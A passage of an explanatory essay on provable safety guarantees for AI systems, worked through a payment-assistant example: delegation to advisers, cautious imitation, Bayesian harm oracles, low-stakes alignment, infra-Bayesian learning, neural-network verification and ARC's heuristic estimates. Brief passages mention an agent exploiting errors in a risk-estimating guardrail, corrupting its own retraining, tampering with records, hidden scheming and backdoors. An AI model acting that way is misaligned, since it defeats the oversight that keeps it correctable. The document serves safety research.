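Proving a guarantee therefore requires an extra assumption. Most proofs assume that every mistake is recoverable or that the environment resets. Others assume that the agent knows enough in advance to avoid disaster or that it can ask for help.

### An adviser who avoids traps

In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can either act or hand the decision to an adviser, whose choice it then observes. The adviser must never take an action that leads into a trap, and in every state must take a best long-run action with probability greater than some $\epsilon$. The adviser can otherwise be mediocre, and if there are no traps, even someone who acts at random qualifies.

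The agent starts with $N$ hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the adviser, and gives them equal probability. It then works in intervals:

1. At the start of an interval, it picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, and plans to follow the best policy under that hypothesis.
2. Before each action, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis gives the adviser some chance of taking that action in that state. If so, it acts. If not, it delegates.
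3. It updates its probabilities after every step and discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

As long as the true hypothesis remains, any action that passes the check is one the real adviser might take, so it does not lead into a trap. Delegating also helps to show which hypotheses are wrong, because the adviser would take the planned action with probability above $\epsilon$ under the hypothesis the agent is following, but would never take it under some other hypothesis.

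Kosoy gives later rewards less weight, so that roughly the next $T$ steps matter. The bound on regret then grows as $T^{3/4}$ and the number of delegations as $T^{1/4}$. If $T$ is 16 times larger, the bound is only 8 times larger and the number of delegations doubles. The agent can end up better than its adviser because it needs to see good actions only some of the time.

The bound also grows with the number of hypotheses, as $N^{3/2}$. Even if the theorem's unspecified constant is 1, guaranteeing an average regret of at most 1% with ten hypotheses takes at least $10^{14}$ decisions, or 27,000 years of payments. The agent might learn much faster, but the theorem does not guarantee it. The proof requires finitely many states and actions, and someone has to set the algorithm's parameters for a particular $T$ in advance.

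The condition on the adviser is also demanding. If the adviser is a clerk who accepts one forged key request in a thousand, the clerk has some chance of entering the trap, and the assistant may conclude that accepting such requests is safe.

Delegative reinforcement learning is part of Kosoy's learning-theoretic programme for AI alignment. Its method is to start from a property that a safe AI should have and look for algorithms that provably have it. The first proofs may need strong assumptions about people and the world, which researchers then try to weaken one by one.

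### When even a few catastrophes are too many

Sublinear regret does not rule out catastrophe. A 0.1% chance of catastrophe at each of a million steps is a tiny average loss, but the risk compounds, as in Yudkowsky's argument about self-modification, and catastrophe becomes almost certain. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) therefore multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step instead of adding up rewards. The product is the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. They require subconstant regret, meaning that the whole gap between the agent's product and a human mentor's shrinks to zero as the number of steps grows.

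In general this is impossible unless the agent keeps asking its mentor. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which it asks falls to zero, its regret in the worst case approaches 1, the maximum, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the inputs into many small sections, each with its own safe action, so an answer about one section gives no information about the others. If there are far more sections than questions, the agent has to guess in most of them.

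The positive theorem needs two further assumptions. First, the mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn in settings without catastrophes, for example one with finite VC dimension if the inputs are also sufficiently spread out. Second, the mentor's action in one case must be nearly as good in similar cases, with a loss at most proportional to the distance between the cases. The algorithm mostly follows a standard learning rule that gives more weight to policies that have agreed with the mentor. It can learn to avoid catastrophes without experiencing one because it asks the mentor for help at random from time to time, and also whenever the current case is too far from every earlier case in which the mentor chose the action the algorithm is about to take.

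If $n$ numbers describe each case, the main factor in the regret bound is $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$. With ten numbers, halving this factor takes about two million times as many decisions. The main factor in the bound on questions is then $T^{41/42}$, which for a year of payments equals 59% of the payments. The assumption about similar cases is also risky for payments, because a forged invoice may differ from a real one by a single digit of the bank account number. The measure of distance between cases would have to give that digit a large weight.

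The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. Both the regret and the number of questions are sublinear, even with infinitely many states and irreversible actions. Kosoy's proof needs a finite set of states, and an agent could eventually ask about every state in such a set. But Plaut and colleagues measure regret against the mentor, so their agent need not become better than the mentor, and the guarantee gives no protection if the mentor is reckless.

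### Acting only when the likely models agree

Another design tries only to imitate a person. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, give the agent a list of models of how the person decides, each with a prior weight, and update the weights whenever the person makes a decision. At each step:

1. The agent ranks the models by their current weight. It keeps each model whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
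2. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it.
3. It acts with those probabilities, and asks the person with whatever probability is left over.

Suppose two models remain. One predicts that the owner would pay an invoice with probability 0.9 and refuse with probability 0.1, while the other predicts 0.7 and 0.3. The assistant pays with probability 0.7, refuses with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.2.

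If the true model has prior weight $w$, it stays among the top models forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$. While it does, the assistant is never more likely to take an action on its own than the owner would be in the same situation, so it never takes on its own an action that the owner would have no chance of taking. This holds in any environment, without resets, because the assistant models only the owner.

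The bound on questions concerns the probability $\theta_t$ of asking at step $t$. With $|A|$ possible actions,

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t}\theta_t^3\Big]\le\frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big).$$

If the right-hand side is $B$, the expected number of questions in the first $T$ steps is at most $B^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, so questions become rarer but need not stop. But suppose the assistant can only pay or refuse, the owner's true model has a prior weight of one in a million, and the company wants that model to stay among the top models with 95% probability. Then $\alpha$ is $5\times10^{-8}$ and $B$ is about $4\times10^{29}$, so the bound would allow the assistant to ask about every payment it ever handles.

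In practice the method can do far better than the theorem's limit. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, with about half a million possible models of the agent. Over 32,768 steps, of which about 12,300 called for a recommendation, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average. No client left in any of 20 runs. If the models started with equal weights, the theorem's limit for the same experiment is about $2\times10^{50}$.

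Cohen and colleagues also bound the probability of bad events that unfold over many steps. If an event would be unlikely enough with the person in charge, it is unlikely with the imitator too. But the bound falls very slowly as the event becomes less likely under the person. For one day of payments with the figures above, it is below 100% only for events that would have a probability below about $e^{-3\times10^{14}}$ with the owner in charge.

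### A cautious oracle

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use the same kind of set to judge actions that another system proposes. Their oracle weighs theories of the world instead of models of a person, and each theory predicts how likely an action is to cause harm. The oracle takes the highest prediction among the theories in the set, and a guardrail blocks the action if that prediction is above a threshold.

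Suppose three theories have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and put the probability that a payment will cause harm at 0.1%, 0.2% and 40%. The weighted average is about 4%, so a guardrail that used the average with a threshold of 5% would let the payment through. The cautious oracle reports 40% and blocks it.

The theorem requires $\alpha<\delta w$, where $w$ is now the prior weight of the true theory. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the oracle's figure is at least the true probability of harm for every action at every time. The proof is short:

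1. As observations come in, the expected value of 1 divided by the true theory's weight never rises. Just as with a share price that nobody expects to rise, the chance that this quantity ever reaches $1/\delta$ times its starting value is at most $\delta$.
2. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the weight of the true theory never falls below $\delta w$.
3. All the weights add up to 1, so a theory with a weight above $\alpha$ is always in the set. The highest prediction in the set is then at least as high as the true theory's.

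The same argument, which does not need independent data, shows why the true model of the person stays on the imitator's list. For independent data, Bengio and colleagues prove that the theory with the largest product of weight and predicted harm eventually gives a safe upper limit, but the theorem does not establish how much data is enough.

One experiment tested the guardrail on an agent with ten actions and 1,024 possible theories of the reward for each action, in a game that ended in an explosion if a reward was too high. With a small $\alpha$, the guardrail kept almost every theory and rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With a large $\alpha$, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. Each theory started with a weight of 1/1,024, so the theorem gives no guarantee once $\alpha$ reaches that value. Nobody would know the true theory's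 weight for a real payment system, and a company that guessed too high would lose the guarantee without noticing.

The theorem also limits the danger of each action but not the total danger. If an agent takes 25 actions, each with a 10% chance of explosion, the chance of at least one explosion is 93%.

Keeping several theories helps when someone can tamper with the records. "Harm occurred" and "the system recorded harm" make identical predictions until the first time the records are wrong, so no earlier data can separate them. If both theories are in the set, and tampering counts as harmful under the theory about actual harm, the oracle can block the first attempt. According to Bengio and colleagues, the main obstacles to using this approach are computing the weights, searching for the most cautious plausible theory, keeping the agent from becoming too cautious to act, and stopping it from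 exploiting errors in the network that estimates the risk.

### When no single decision matters much

In *low stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano also sets catastrophes aside, but he does so to separate the problem of finding a good objective from the problem of making an AI robust. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

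Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected total utility if the AI outputs $y$ at step $t$ and behaves as an aligned system would from then on. Let $y_t$ be its actual output and $y_t^*$ the aligned one. Once the AI has output $y_t$, the best that can still happen is that it acts well from the next step, so $U_{t+1}(y_{t+1}^*)=U_t(y_t)$. The terms in between therefore cancel, and the total shortfall compared with an aligned system is

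$$\sum_{t}\big[U_t(y_t^*)-U_t(y_t)\big].$$

Each term includes all the lasting damage from one decision. If no decision can cause a loss of more than $\rho$, and retraining takes $k$ steps to catch up, Christiano's goal is a total shortfall of order $\rho k\sqrt T$. Under that bound, the average shortfall per step shrinks to zero as $T$ grows, even if the distribution shifts along the way, because the system performs badly for a while after each shift and then adapts.

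The bound may apply to the payment assistant. Suppose the company retrains it every night and counts each day as one decision, so that $k$ is 1 and $\rho$ is the most it could lose in a day. Leaving out constants, the bound for the first year is $\sqrt{365}\,\rho$, or about 19 days of worst-case losses. For ten years it is about 60 days, so the daily average falls from about 5% of $\rho$ to under 2%. If retraining took a week, these figures would be seven times higher. A company that can refund every mistake might accept such a bound, but it would not show that the assistant never pays without consent.

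The bound does not usefully limit the loss from an irreversible decision. If one wrong action can destroy everything of value over all $T$ steps, then $\rho$ is proportional to $T$, and $\rho\sqrt T$ is more than the total at stake, so the bound is still true but allows the loss of everything. The same would happen if the assistant could corrupt its own retraining, or let a thief take over the owners' keys before the next update.

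Even where the stakes are low, gradient descent has a proven $\sqrt T$ guarantee only for convex losses, where any local minimum is also a global minimum. Neural network losses are not convex. Christiano expects a similar bound for them but does not prove it. He also assumes a perfect objective, which is the part of the problem he wants to work on. He warns that low stakes can still be frightening, because a situation could deteriorate in a thousand small steps, none of which people understand.

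### What realizability costs

The theorems about delegation, imitation and the oracle all assume realizability, which means that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses. Without it, more data can make an agent confidently wrong. Suppose the assistant considers just two hypotheses about a new supplier: each invoice is genuine with probability 99.9%, or each is genuine with probability 90%. The supplier is a fraudster who sends 1,000 genuine small invoices and then a forged one for a million dollars. Neither hypothesis matches the true rule, which is that invoices are genuine until the amount is worth stealing. If both hypotheses started out equally likely, the odds in favour of the more trusting one are about $10^{45}$ to 1 by the time the forged invoice arrives.

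A longer list helps, but it cannot contain everything, because the world includes people and programs at least as complex as the agent, and some of them are trying to predict what it will do. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) explains the difficulty with two players who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in the class may not belong to the class itself, and if one player uses such a strategy, the other's assumption is false. This "grain of truth" problem remains open in general, despite some progress.

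One alternative is an agnostic guarantee, which makes no assumption about the world and compares the learner with the best policy in a given set. This works for simple prediction problems and short lists of policies. Kosoy and Pathak report that such guarantees are usually infeasible for agents that act, because learners would need too much data or computation.

### Hypotheses that leave things open

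Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, lets a hypothesis describe only part of the world. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis assigns a probability to everything the agent might observe, whereas an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions consistent with that partial description. The agent does not assign probabilities to the distributions in the set. It picks the action whose worst-case expected reward across the set is highest.

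Suppose the assistant can pay an invoice at once or phone the owner first. It has a hypothesis about how well phone calls work but none about how fraudsters behave. Paying at once might earn anything from −100 to 10 on average, depending on the fraudsters, and phoning earns between 4 and 6. The worst-case average is −100 for paying at once and 4 for phoning, so the assistant phones.

Regret changes to match. If $h(x)$ is the set of distributions that the true hypothesis allows after action $x$, then

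$$V^*=\max_x\,\min_{P\in h(x)}\mathbb E_P[r],\qquad R_T=TV^*-\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big].$$

In the example, $V^*$ is 4. Sublinear regret guarantees the learner an average reward close to 4 or higher, however the fraudsters behave. If they all stop committing fraud and paying at once would have earned 10, the missed 6 does not count as regret.

Such guarantees often require a lot of computing time. Kosoy and Pathak studied a geometrically simple case where actions are points in one ball, outcomes are points in another, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy. A basic version of their learner repeats one action for a whole block of rounds and averages the outcomes to reduce noise. If the average falls outside the region it treats as possible, it enlarges the region. It then picks either the action with the best worst case within that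 region or an action for which the region contains no outcome, to learn more about that action. With blocks of about $T^{2/3}$ rounds, its regret grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$.

The paper's main theorem gives a learner whose regret grows roughly as $\sqrt T$ and whose running time is polynomial in $T$ and the size of the problem. No learner can improve on $\sqrt T$ by more than logarithmic factors. But the paper also proves that several small generalisations of the problem are NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them would imply that P equals NP.

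In that setting, the same actions are available in every round and nothing the agent does has a lasting effect, so there are no traps. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) also considers problems in which actions change the agent's situation. In one of its examples, a hypothesis recommends one action in each situation and makes no prediction about the other actions. For the recommended action, it predicts only that the reward plus a score for the next situation will average at least a certain amount.

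*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, built for problems in which the situation does not change. When an ordinary Bayesian agent observes something, it drops the possibilities that did not happen. The infra-Bayesian agent keeps a record of the reward it would have expected from them, so that its later choices stay consistent with its original plan. In an environment with uncertainty that it could not express as probabilities, it had lower worst-case regret than ordinary learning agents.

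Aryal and colleagues also tried Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave behind a thousand dollars in an open one. Their agent took only the closed box, the choice with the highest reward. Fraudsters make cruder predictions of this kind when they choose their methods by guessing what the assistant will accept.

Infra-Bayesianism weakens the realizability assumption but still requires at least one of the partial hypotheses to be true. The hypothesis "anything can happen" is always true, but its worst case is so bad that a guarantee based on it is worthless. To get a useful guarantee, the company would need a hypothesis that is weak enough to be true but specific enough to rule out disaster, such as "nobody can forge the owner's signature".

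## Proving properties of the trained network itself

Once training stops, the company can try to prove a property of the finished network for every input in some region. The proof doesn't rely on learning theory, so it needs no independent samples or list of hypotheses, and it still holds if fraudsters pick the worst input in the region. The obstacles are the amount of computation and the difficulty of stating the property. Undecidability is not an obstacle, because a network with a fixed number of layers always halts.

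### A network with two neurons

Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(z,0)$. A positive total passes through unchanged and a negative one becomes zero. Let $x_1$ be the amount on an invoice and $x_2$ the amount the account owner approved, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Two ReLU neurons can measure the mismatch:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)=|x_1-x_2|.$$

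Suppose an engineer wants to prove an upper limit on $f$ using interval arithmetic, which tracks only the lowest and highest value each number can take. Since $x_1-x_2$ lies between −1 and 1, each neuron outputs a value between 0 and 1, so their sum is at most 2. This limit is true but twice as high as necessary, because the method ignores that the two neurons are never both positive.

Splitting the problem into cases gives the exact limit:

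1. If $x_1\ge x_2$, the second neuron outputs 0 and the first outputs $x_1-x_2$, which is at most 1.
2. If $x_1<x_2$, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs $x_2-x_1$, which is also at most 1.

For each combination of neurons that are on and off, the network is a linear function, which is easy to maximise. But each additional neuron can double the number of combinations, so a network with 300 neurons has up to $2^{300}$. Many of them never occur, but nobody knows a method that always avoids this exponential growth.

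There is good reason to think that no such method exists. In the problem called 3-SAT, a formula consists of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Let an input of 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The neuron

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1-x_A-(1-x_B)-x_C\big)$$

outputs 1 if the choice breaks this clause and 0 if it doesn't. Adding up one such neuron per clause counts the broken clauses, and two more neurons per variable can detect inputs strictly between 0 and 1, so that the property can exclude them. The formula is then unsatisfiable exactly if the count is at least 1 for every remaining input. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, and with it every problem in the class NP. This makes verification NP-hard.

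Like Yao's theorem about policies, this result is about the hardest cases. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on a contest that included 100 networks built from 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. Four of the thirteen tools solved all 100 networks.

### How verifiers work

A solver-based verifier translates the network into constraints, with a yes-or-no variable for whether each neuron is on, and adds the constraint that the property fails. If a general-purpose solver shows that no input meets all the constraints, the property holds throughout the region. Otherwise the solver returns a counterexample. Given enough time, this method always reaches one of the two answers. Some solvers also use failed combinations to shorten the search. If two neurons can't both be on, the solver skips every other combination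 in which they are.

Abstract interpretation avoids listing cases. At each layer, it encloses all the values the neurons could take in a simpler shape and works out where the next layer sends that shape. Interval arithmetic uses a box. Better shapes keep track of how neurons depend on one another. For example, when $z$ lies between −1 and 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ never exceeds $(z+1)/2$. Applying this to both neurons gives

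$$f(x_1,x_2)\le\frac{x_1-x_2+1}{2}+\frac{x_2-x_1+1}{2}=1.$$

The inputs cancel, so the limit is exact without any splitting. In deeper networks, the shapes usually become looser with each layer. Abstract interpretation can raise false alarms because a shape may contain values that no input produces. If it proves the property, the property holds, but if it fails to, the property may still be true.

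Branch and bound combines the two approaches. It computes a quick bound of this kind, and if the bound is too loose, it splits the problem in two, either by dividing the region or by treating a neuron's on and off states as separate cases, and bounds each half. It repeats this until it has proved the property for every piece or found a counterexample. The most successful tools in the competition run this search on graphics processors.

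Randomised smoothing proves something about a modified system. Suppose a network reads the amount from a scanned invoice. The smoothed version adds random noise to the scan many times and returns the most common reading. If noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ leads to the reading "$40" with probability at least $p>\tfrac12$, the smoothed version reads "$40" on every scan within a distance of

$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

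where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The company estimates $p$ by sampling. If 10,000 noisy copies all give the same reading, the rule of three puts $p$ at 0.9997 or more with 95% confidence, and the distance is about $3.4\sigma$. A million copies extend it only to about $4.5\sigma$.

This method works for a network of any size because it doesn't depend on the network's internals. But the guarantee is statistical, and it doesn't cover the original network without the noise. The method also suits images better than text, because small amounts of noise can be added to pixel values but not to words. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) describes a statistical certificate that a language model fails on at most a set share of perturbed variants of a prompt, such as one in ten, but an attacker could search for the variants that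 fail.

### What verifiers have proved

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 problems. The winner, a branch-and-bound tool called α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. These are some of its results:

| Network | Parameters | Property to prove | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same class throughout a box around a sentence's paraphrases | 1,080 of 1,080 |
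| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice to the pilot obeys a given safety rule | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same class if every colour value changes by at most 1/255 | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Same class after small changes to the image | 160 of 200 |
| Image classifier VGG-16 | 138 million | Same class after small changes to one or more pixels | 18 of 18 |

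The difficulty of a problem depends more on how many neurons can switch between on and off within the region than on the number of parameters. The competition's winner had no trouble with the largest network, although some of that network's problems let only a single pixel change. One set of problems in the competition came from a program that makes verification harder by rewriting a network so that more neurons can switch, without changing what the network computes.

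The aircraft networks are the most useful example for a safety case. They have only five inputs, all with a physical meaning, so engineers could write rules that cover large ranges of real situations. When researchers first verified them, some problems took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

The sentence classifiers come closer to what the payment assistant does. Each receives 30 numbers that a language model computes from a sentence, and one of the two classifiers decides whether the user is asking if they are talking to a machine. For 662 of the 1,080 boxes, the verifier found a point that the network misclassified. The proof did not cover the language model that computes the 30 numbers.

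Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once. Vibecheck, which came second, had no such errors, although the AI model Claude had written it in two months. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, far more than the winner. But the people who set those problems had removed most of the images with known counterexamples, so the results can't show whether ACT's extra proofs are sound. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

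Current language models are far larger than any of these networks. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) put a large one at roughly a trillion parameters, about 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. Even the 7-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples is 50 times as large as VGG-16.

Researchers have begun to verify small language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. It tested whether the model's first choice of next token could change when the numbers representing each token varied slightly. In 45 of 50 cases, the paper certified that the first choice would still beat the other 19 likeliest tokens, and in 20 of 50 that it would beat every other token in the vocabulary of about 50,000. The calculation is not a complete proof, because it relies on an error estimate from sampling,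 multiplied by a safety factor of two. The variations were also at most 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so they included no real prompt except the original. A certificate like this for a payment assistant would not cover a request with even one word changed.

*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) studies classifiers that flag harmful requests, including one built on Llama-3.1-8B. Its guarantees cover regions of a classifier's internal representations, not the texts that produce them. For the Llama classifier, the certified region covered an estimated 80% of harmful requests, based on a statistical model fitted to examples. For a classifier built on BERT, a smaller model, the estimate was 55% or 100%, depending on the alarm threshold.

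Another approach examines everything a model might write in reply to a prompt. *Veriphi* (2026) mentions a system called BEAVER that systematically explores possible outputs to check rules that, once broken, stay broken whatever the model writes next, such as "contains no transfer order". Suppose replies with a total probability of 70% finish without such an order, 1% contain one, and the search hasn't reached the rest. The probability of a transfer order must then lie between 1% and 30%, and further searching narrows the range. This range would be a guarantee about the model's text, but only for the prompts that someone has checked.

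### Objections about size and rounding

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, the Hypothesis maintainer who gave the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argues that a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. The competition results mostly support this, since tools can handle more than 100 million parameters, but only for narrow properties of image classifiers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that solvers and abstract interpretation so far work only on small networks, but predicts that researchers will become able to verify individual properties of models with billions of parameters.

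Size also makes it hard to connect a network to the rest of a proof. Engineers who want to prove something about a whole payment system would normally use a proof assistant, a program for writing and checking mathematics. But Daggitt (2026) warns in a talk that just writing a network's parameters into a proof assistant may crash it.

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that proofs often treat a computer's numbers as real numbers. In the 16-bit format that many networks use, 2048 + 1 rounds to 2048, so (2048 + 1) − 2048 is 0, while (2048 − 2048) + 1 is 1. Graphics processors may add the same numbers in different orders, which can change the result, and a proof over the real numbers would not account for this. Hatfield-Dodds concludes that such proofs are completely irrelevant to the model people run.

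A proof can still hold despite rounding errors if it leaves enough margin. If the assistant's score for "pay" stays at least 0.5 below the level that triggers a payment, and rounding can change the score by at most 0.01, rounding cannot trigger a payment. Some tools include rounding errors in their bounds, as PyRAT, which came third in the competition, does when it runs on an ordinary processor. The organisers now check each counterexample by running the actual network in a fixed version of the software, but they acknowledge that the verdict on borderline inputs can still depend on numerical details. Judging a claimed proof therefore requires both the margin and a proven limit on rounding error, though in a very deep network that limit may be too loose to help.

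### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

The standard tools do not use any explanation of why a network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether such an explanation can shorten a proof. They trained one-layer transformers to output the largest of several numbers and proved lower bounds on the networks' accuracy.

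Suppose a network is trained to output the largest of four numbers, each from 0 to 63. Running it on all 16.8 million inputs gives its exact accuracy, but with ten numbers there would be about $10^{18}$ inputs. If a researcher finds that the network pays most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output, a proof can check the attention for each of the 4,096 pairs of numbers and the copying for each of the 64 numbers. This takes thousands of steps instead of millions. But because the proof checks the parts separately, it has to assume that their worst cases occur together, even if no input combines them, so the guaranteed accuracy is lower than the true accuracy.

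Gross and colleagues found that understanding how the network works allowed shorter proofs, and that the tightness of the bound could be used to test the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for this purpose. A wrong explanation can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false, because the proof checks the explanation against the network's parameters.

The main obstacle was "structureless errors", the small differences between the explanation and the real parameters that follow no pattern. Suppose 10,000 leftover terms can each shift a score by up to 0.01 in either direction. A proof must allow for all of them shifting the score in the same direction, for a total of 100. If their signs were random and independent, the typical shift would be about 1. If the right answer's score led by 10, the network would then almost always be correct, but the proof would fail.

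Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, avoided this problem by changing the network. The task was to decide whether a single or a double quotation mark should close a quotation. Somani started with a model the size of GPT-2, removed the steps that rescale the numbers between layers, and replaced selected attention heads (the parts that decide which earlier tokens to use) with short programs. The resulting chain of three connections gave the right answer on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. The proof used exact fractions and took 67 seconds. It also showed that the answer stays the same if each of the numbers just before the output changes by up to 0.01.

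Anyone could check the 1,280 answers by running the model, so the proof adds most where it covers infinitely many small changes to the internal numbers. The proof applies to the rebuilt model, not the one that training produced. Somani found that circuits extracted from the trained model were repeatedly almost but not exactly right on prompts outside the data used to find them. For the nearly identical task of closing brackets, the only exact circuit kept all 144 attention heads. An explanation that is right 99.9% of the time may satisfy a researcher who wants to understand a network, but it can't support a proof about every case.

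### Replacing the network with a program

Tegmark proposes using machine learning to discover an algorithm and then running the algorithm without the neural network. In a demonstration with Ziming Liu, a network learned to add binary numbers, and an automatic method extracted a Python program from the network that did the same thing. The researchers then proved the program correct in Dafny, a language for verified software.

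For example, such a proof can show that a program adds binary numbers of any length correctly, which no amount of testing could establish. At each position, the program adds two digits and the carry from the previous position. It writes 1 if the total is odd, and carries 1 if the total is at least 2. If the earlier digits and the carry are right, the next digit and carry are right too, so by induction the whole sum is right. The proof doesn't cover the network, which may still go wrong on very long numbers, but this doesn't matter if the company runs only the program.

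Proving the extracted program correct may be easier than extracting a short program from the network. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, 2025) reports that off-the-shelf language models, given a formal specification, wrote verified programs for 82% of problems in Dafny and 27% in Lean, another proof language. Extraction works for addition because a short algorithm exists, but nobody knows a short algorithm for deciding whether an email gives consent.

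Tegmark suggests that most of a language model's parameters store facts and that researchers could separate these from a much smaller set of algorithms to verify. This would help where the risk comes from the reasoning. But if the assistant has to know that "leave it with me" usually isn't approval to pay, an error in the stored facts could still lead a verified algorithm to make the payment.

### Estimates that can be revised

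The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded, pursues heuristic arguments instead of strict proofs. Its researcher Mark Xu discussed the paper *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* in an interview with Filan (2023). The method is to estimate a quantity by treating its parts as unrelated, then revise the estimate if someone points out a connection. With a heuristic argument, one would assume that 10,000 small errors mostly cancel, whereas a proof has to allow for all of them pushing the same way.

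The two-neuron network shows how such an estimate works. Suppose both inputs are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The difference $x_1-x_2$ then has an average of 0 and a variance of $1/6$. If it followed a normal distribution, each neuron's average output would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{6}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx0.163,$$

and the network's average output would be about 0.326. The real distribution is a triangle and has thinner tails than a normal one. A correction for this raises the estimate to 0.334. The exact answer is 1/3, and the calculation came close without running the network on any input. However, it doesn't prove any limit on its own error.

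Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, apply the same approach to larger networks. They track averages, variances and higher corrections from layer to layer. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, their estimates beat random sampling for the same amount of computing, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. They also prove that for a fixed depth and a certain family of neurons, their method beats sampling on average once the layers are wide enough. Its advantage grows as events become rarer, and the payment company most needs help with very rare failures because it can't run enough tests to measure them.

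These networks had random parameters, but training makes parameters far from random. ARC bases its hope on a conjecture it calls the matching sampling principle. According to *Low probability estimation*, the principle is that if random sampling can estimate a quantity, an algorithm that uses the network's internal structure can estimate it at least as well.

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account, explains why this might help against deception. The estimate must never assume that a network's unseen behaviour resembles its observed behaviour. For example, suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers below $2^{30}$ to learn whether such numbers more often have an even or an odd number of prime factors, and finds 530 even and 470 odd. Extrapolating from this sample gives "even" an average lead of $60/1000$, or 6%. ARC's kind of estimate starts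 from zero and counts only the numbers checked, which gives $60/2^{30}$, or 0.000006%. Similarly, an estimate of how an assistant behaves unsupervised would have to come from its parameters and not from its supervised payments.

For trained networks, most of the plan is still missing. ARC wants to watch training and record each new piece of structure as it appears, because cryptographers think a finished program can be scrambled so that nobody can work out how it operates. But ARC admits that it doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of using structure to improve an estimate, and says that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". It also calls the question of what behaviour to reward the most neglected part of the plan.

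*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* argues that an explanation of limited length has to leave things out, and that a hidden tendency to scheme could be among them, since it may contribute nothing to the performance the explanation covers. The method would have to capture the scheming reliably without wasting space on everything else that is irrelevant to performance. In 2026, a commenter who had returned to ARC replied that ARC had much clearer answers to most of these questions than a year earlier, though not necessarily more comforting ones.

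### Writing down "consent"

Most of the properties in the verification competition are easy to state. If $x$ is a scanned invoice and $c(x)$ is the amount a network reads from it, robustness near $x$ means

$$\text{for every }x'\text{ with }\max_i|x'_i-x_i|\le\epsilon,\qquad c(x')=c(x).$$

Robustness compares a network's output only with its own output on nearby inputs, so a network that misreads $40 as $400 can still be robust. A robustness proof would still be useful because it would rule out any hidden trigger within the region it covers, including the backdoors described by Goldwasser and colleagues. On a network with such a backdoor, a verifier should run out of time, since only the holder of the key can feasibly find a counterexample.

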